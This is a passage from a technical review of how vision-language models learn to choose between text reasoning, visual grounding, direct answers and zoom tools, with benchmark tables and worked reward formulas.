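
A fixed rule assigns a style to each type of task, such as text for mathematics and boxes for small objects. It needs no extra computation and is easy to check. But it works only if the type of each question is known, and the best rule can differ between models. When Li and colleagues trained a small and a larger model to choose between text and boxes, the larger one used text more often on subjects such as geography, probably because it had more background knowledge.

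A separate classifier picks the style before the main model starts. The router that Kim and colleagues trained for background knowledge works this way, though its gains were small. A classifier can work with a closed model that outsiders can't retrain. But it needs examples of which style worked on which question, and those examples may no longer apply when the main model changes.

A model that chooses the style itself needs no extra component and can learn from its own successes and failures. However, it needs training, because prompting alone rarely gets a model to really choose.

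### Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts

In *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, Li and colleagues built such a model from Qwen2.5-VL. Each reply begins with a special token for either grounded or text-based reasoning. This token guides the rest of the reply, and software can force either mode by supplying the token itself.

Fine-tuning on both kinds of chain taught the model how to use each mode, but not when to use it. The 3-billion-parameter version chose grounding for 31% of the questions in MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, and scored 60.4%, compared with 62.5% when it used text alone. Further fine-tuning used chains from whichever mode had done better on each question. This made the model's choices worse, and it grounded 86% of its MathVista answers.

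Describing the two modes in the prompt, without fine-tuning, also failed. Only 0.03% of the attempts during reinforcement learning contained coordinates.

#### Rewarding the better mode

Reinforcement learning taught the choice in four steps:

1. For each question, software fixes the opening token so that four attempts use grounding and four use text.
2. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct answer and for the right format.
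3. The algorithm compares the two modes and uses the result to train the opening token.
4. It trains the remaining tokens with the usual GRPO scores, computed over all eight attempts.

Fixing the opening token matters because a model that already prefers one mode might never try the other. The score for grounding is

A_grounded = Φ((μ_g − μ_t) / √(σ_g² + σ_t²))

and the score for text is 1 − A_grounded. Here μ_g and μ_t are the mean rewards of the grounded and text attempts, and σ_g² and σ_t² are their variances. Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If rewards were normally distributed, A_grounded would be the probability that a grounded attempt earns more than a text one.

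Ignoring the format reward, suppose three of the four grounded attempts and one of the four text attempts are correct. The means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both variances are 0.1875. The difference in means, 0.5, divided by √0.375 is 0.82, and Φ(0.82) is about 0.79. The token for grounding therefore gets 0.79 and the token for text gets 0.21.

Rewards of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so this is an approximation, but a close one. Of the 16 ways to pair a grounded attempt with a text one, grounding wins 9, loses 1 and ties 6, which gives 0.75 if each tie counts as half a win.

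#### How good the choices were

The 3-billion-parameter model answered eight benchmarks in each mode alone and then with a free choice. The last column counts a question as correct if either mode got it right, which is what a perfect choice would achieve:

| Benchmark | Grounded only | Text only | Free choice | Grounding chosen | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 66.1% | 68.1% | 69.8% | 2% | 74.8% |
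| MathVision | 22.1% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 0% | 30.9% |
| MathVerse | 33.9% | 34.9% | 35.2% | 0% | 41.7% |
| WeMath | 32.1% | 32.6% | 33.8% | 0% | 38.3% |
| MMStar | 56.3% | 58.5% | 59.3% | 51% | 67.6% |
| V* | 76.4% | 58.6% | 77.1% | 99% | 78.5% |
| POPE | 88.2% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 100% | 95.6% |
| SpatialScore | 18.5% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 59% | 27.8% |
| Average | 49.3% | 47.3% | 50.8% | not given | 56.8% |

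The model sensibly learned to use text for mathematics, and grounding for small objects (V*) and for checking whether an object is present (POPE). On average, it still scored 6.0 points below what a perfect choice between the two modes would achieve. But that perfect-choice score is inflated because it also counts lucky answers. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so whenever the two modes disagree, one of them must be right.

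A fixed rule of using text reasoning for the four mathematics benchmarks and grounded reasoning for the rest would have averaged 49.8%, one point below the free choice. Picking the better mode for each benchmark with hindsight would have averaged 50.1%.

Choosing between modes explains little of even the small advantage over the hindsight rule. More than two-thirds of that advantage comes from the mathematics benchmarks, where the model used text at least 98% of the time, as the rule would. On MathVision, the model almost always chose text, yet it scored 1.5 points more than when forced to use text. Chance may explain some of this difference. The free-choice model also got a second attempt, in the other mode, if a chain reached 8,192 tokens without an answer.

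MMStar is a better test because its questions are varied. The model grounded 92% of its answers about natural images, 39% about art, 8% about documents and none about geometry. Choosing the style for each question scored 0.8 points higher than using text for every question, a difference of about 12 questions out of 1,500.

The training method also helped. Ordinary GRPO averaged 49.6%, sampling both modes equally raised this to 50.3%, and adding the score for the better mode raised it to 50.8%. A model trained on the same mixture of chains without the opening tokens averaged only 48.5%.

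When the model chose a mode on MMStar, about 97% of its attention went to text and 3% to the image. Its choice may therefore depend more on words such as "perimeter" or "background" than on the image. If so, the model could struggle when a question's difficulty isn't clear from its wording, as with "how many?", which is easy to answer for three apples but hard for a dense crowd.

### Learning to skip the chain

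Both modes in that model write a chain. Other researchers have trained models to leave it out when a direct answer is enough.

#### Dropping thoughts at random

In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first told models to skip reasoning on easy questions. The models almost always reasoned anyway, and skipped only twice on a set of geometry problems. The researchers then took a set of reasoning chains, blanked out a random half of them, fine-tuned the models on the full set, and trained them further with GRPO. The reward did not favour short replies, but the models skipped reasoning more often as training went on.

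On a counting task, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called TON, reached 98.5% with an average of 28 tokens, compared with 93.5% and 227 tokens after ordinary GRPO. On the geometry problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 61% with 112 tokens, compared with 44% and 1,069 tokens.

The gains in accuracy may not come from skipping, because the baseline seems to have had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on these two tasks. On phone navigation, where the researchers did fine-tune the baseline, the smaller model picked exactly the right action 59% of the time with either method, though TON cut its output per task from 3,664 tokens to 922. The larger model improved from 23% to 45% with TON, but its baseline had done far worse than the smaller model's, which suggests a poor training run.

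#### Describing without reasoning

A model can also describe the image and then answer without further reasoning. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) presents AVR, a model that chooses among a direct answer, a description followed by an answer, and a description followed by reasoning and an answer.

A correct reply earns 1 + f and a wrong one −f, where f is largest for direct answers and smallest for full chains. If a format gives the right answer with probability p, its expected reward is

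p(1 + f) − (1 − p)f = p + (2p − 1)f

A larger f therefore raises the average reward only when p is above one half. Suppose f is 0.3 for a direct answer and 0.1 for a full chain. On an easy question where both are right 95% of the time, the average reward is 1.22 for the direct answer and 1.04 for the chain. On a harder question where the direct answer is right 60% of the time and the chain 80%, the averages are 0.66 and 0.86. The full reward also penalises very long replies, and early in training it favours formats the model has used less.

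The results for AVR, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with average tokens in brackets, were:

| Benchmark | Ordinary version | Thinking version | AVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 37.9% (878) | 45.8% (1,724) | 43.1% (489) |
| MathVision | 33.3% (836) | 40.3% (1,824) | 39.2% (511) |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 84.8% (45) | 81.3% (477) | 85.6% (59) |
| TextVQA | 76.3% (52) | 77.5% (501) | 80.3% (64) |
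| MMMU | 49.1% (833) | 58.3% (1,332) | 59.8% (129) |
| MMMU-Pro | 28.4% (540) | 36.7% (1,528) | 38.2% (479) |
| MMBench | 70.9% (136) | 75.5% (1,467) | 76.4% (224) |

AVR used 78% fewer tokens than the thinking version on average and was about one point more accurate. It lost accuracy only in mathematics, where long chains help most. For reading text, the ordinary version did almost as well as AVR with even fewer tokens, so a fixed rule would have worked there too.

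#### Training on a stored set of answers

Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, collected direct answers from the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and long chains from its thinking version. They scored every reply for correctness, format and length, then fine-tuned one model on all of them, giving more weight to replies with higher scores. Their method, DR-BOLT, aims for this share of direct answers to a question:

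p(direct) = αZ_d / (αZ_d + (1 − α)Z_c)

Z_d is the average of exp(reward/β) over the direct answers, and Z_c is the same average over the chains. α is the share of direct answers to aim for before considering rewards, here 0.5, and β sets how strongly rewards count. Suppose β is 0.1, a correct direct answer gets a reward of 1, and a correct chain gets 0.9 because of its length. If both styles are always correct, the target is 73% direct answers. If the direct answers are always wrong and get 0, the target is practically zero.

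The researchers trained one model on ScienceQA and another on a different dataset for the other three benchmarks. Accuracy, with average words per reply in brackets, was:

| Method | ScienceQA | MathVision | DynaMath | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 94.3% (7) | 24.4% (396) | 61.3% (206) | 27.8% (265) |
| Thinking version | 95.4% (288) | 36.8% (5,775) | 65.4% (2,697) | 37.7% (3,082) |
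| GRPO | 96.2% (201) | 46.3% (2,498) | 76.9% (1,402) | 49.8% (2,006) |
| TON | 96.3% (36) | 48.8% (1,506) | 77.5% (496) | 51.9% (747) |
| DR-BOLT | 96.7% (20) | 60.6% (1,058) | 79.9% (371) | 58.1% (386) |

DR-BOLT wrote long chains for only 24% of the replies on the last three benchmarks and had the best accuracy throughout. Reasoning had little room to improve accuracy on ScienceQA, where the thinking version wrote about 40 times as many words as the ordinary one and scored 1.1 points higher.

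The large gains on MathVision need some caution because the thinking version scored only 36.8%, while Huang and colleagues measured 48.2% for the same model. Chains of almost 6,000 words may often have hit the output limit before reaching an answer, in which case some of DR-BOLT's advantage comes from finishing its answers.

A model that learns when to skip its chain of thought can also end up using the same mode for almost every question. Of the stored replies, 70% were direct answers, so Lin and colleagues gave the chains extra weight to compensate. Without the extra weight, the model wrote long chains in only 0.13% of its replies, and its MathVision score fell to 26.0%.

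#### Stopping partway

A model can also start reasoning and stop once it has reasoned enough. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tests a stopping rule on four Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. On MMStar, the rule cut total output by 23–85%. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 but by only 0.07 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, accuracy fell by about one point for one of the Gemma models.

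Part of the benefit came from questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered. Without the rule, the smaller Qwen model failed to reach an answer on 297 of the 1,500 MMStar questions, and the rule reduced this to 24. Its accuracy hardly changed, however, so stopping early probably lost about as many correct answers on other questions as it gained on these.

### Do leading models know when to look closer?

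Leading models can already choose between reasoning in text and using tools to crop, rotate or enhance an image. *AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they choose. Each model answered first in text without tools, then again with tools available. The researchers counted a question as needing tools if the model failed it without them, so the same question could be labelled differently for different models.

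They scored the choices with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect choices and 0 for choices no better than chance:

| Model | Needed tools: used | Needed tools: not used | No need: used | No need: not used | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 482 | 50 | 392 | 376 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 286 | 90 | 437 | 487 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 284 | 17 | 703 | 296 | 0.24 |
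| Qwen3-VL-8B | 328 | 240 | 381 | 351 | 0.06 |
| DeepEyes | 662 | 0 | 638 | 0 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 chose best, but it still used tools on half of the questions it could answer without them. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 70%. Both seldom skipped a tool they needed. MCC treats the two mistakes alike, but an unnecessary crop mostly wastes tokens, while a missing one can lead to a wrong answer. This may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues found only a weak connection between good choices and accuracy. Both models are well behind current ones, which may choose better.

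### Do hand-written templates still matter?

Templates that first ask for a description or a scene graph seem to add little to models that already reason by default. The closed models in DISSECT gained less than a point from their own descriptions. As early as 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic said in a comment reposted by the software developer Simon Willison that text prompts could improve Claude's reasoning about information it had extracted from an image, but could hardly improve its vision.

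Resolution explains part of this limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels and shrinks images that exceed a model's limits. Its high-resolution models shrink a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to about 2,200 pixels wide. The 40-pixel umbrella then measures about 22 pixels, less than one patch. Yasser and Abrams (2025) write that when a detail is too small, "no amount of prompting recovers it". Their Anthropic guide, *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail*, now includes measurements from July 2026.

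They gave two Claude models a tool that crops and enlarges any region, and tested them on 100 of Surge AI's questions about dense charts:

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, zoom tool | Cost per question, no tool | Cost per question, zoom tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 73% | $0.08 | $0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 44% | $0.02 | $0.64 |

These gains are far larger than any template produced on a strong model in the earlier experiments, and each additional correct answer cost about $2. The tool also lets a model work for many rounds instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra rounds.

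One of their examples shows that magnification alone can help. The task is to tell which of two lines on a six-line chart is higher near a crossing, where they are about 8 pixels apart. Fable 5 answered correctly in 4 of 40 attempts without the tool and in all 40 with it. The chart was small enough for Claude to receive at full size, so the crops only spread the existing pixels over more patches. This matches what Ge and colleagues found with open models. But magnification isn't always enough, since Sonnet 5 answered correctly in only 1 of 10 attempts with the tool.

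Users may not need to build such a tool. Yasser and Abrams note that a Claude agent able to run code will typically write its own script to crop and magnify images. Google has trained Gemini 3 Flash to do the same. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) reports that letting the model run code improves quality by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks.

#### What a prompt can still do

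Prompts still matter for behaviour that a model doesn't start by itself. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash could zoom without instructions, but Doshi writes that rotating an image or doing visual calculations still required an explicit request. A user with a sideways scan would do better to ask for a rotation than for a careful description.

A prompt can also prevent confusion over coordinates. Anthropic's guide recommends giving Claude the image's dimensions, stating that pixel coordinates start at the top left, and telling it to zoom in on anything too small to read confidently. The guide advises against using coordinates from 0 to 1. The same advice could work badly for a model such as Qwen3-VL, which uses a scale of 0 to 1,000.

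Worked examples are another option. A separate guide from Anthropic says they still improve accuracy on visual tasks and demonstrates this with a speedometer. An example can show the model how to read an unfamiliar dial, which a general instruction to think step by step doesn't do.

Some developers now offer a setting for how much a model reasons. Google's *Agentic vision*, a guide to its Gemini models for robotics, recommends a low thinking level for spatial tasks such as object detection. This advice is consistent with earlier results, in which chains of thought made older models worse at perception tasks. With such a setting, an application can again follow the fixed rule, using a low level to locate objects and a high level to solve geometry problems.
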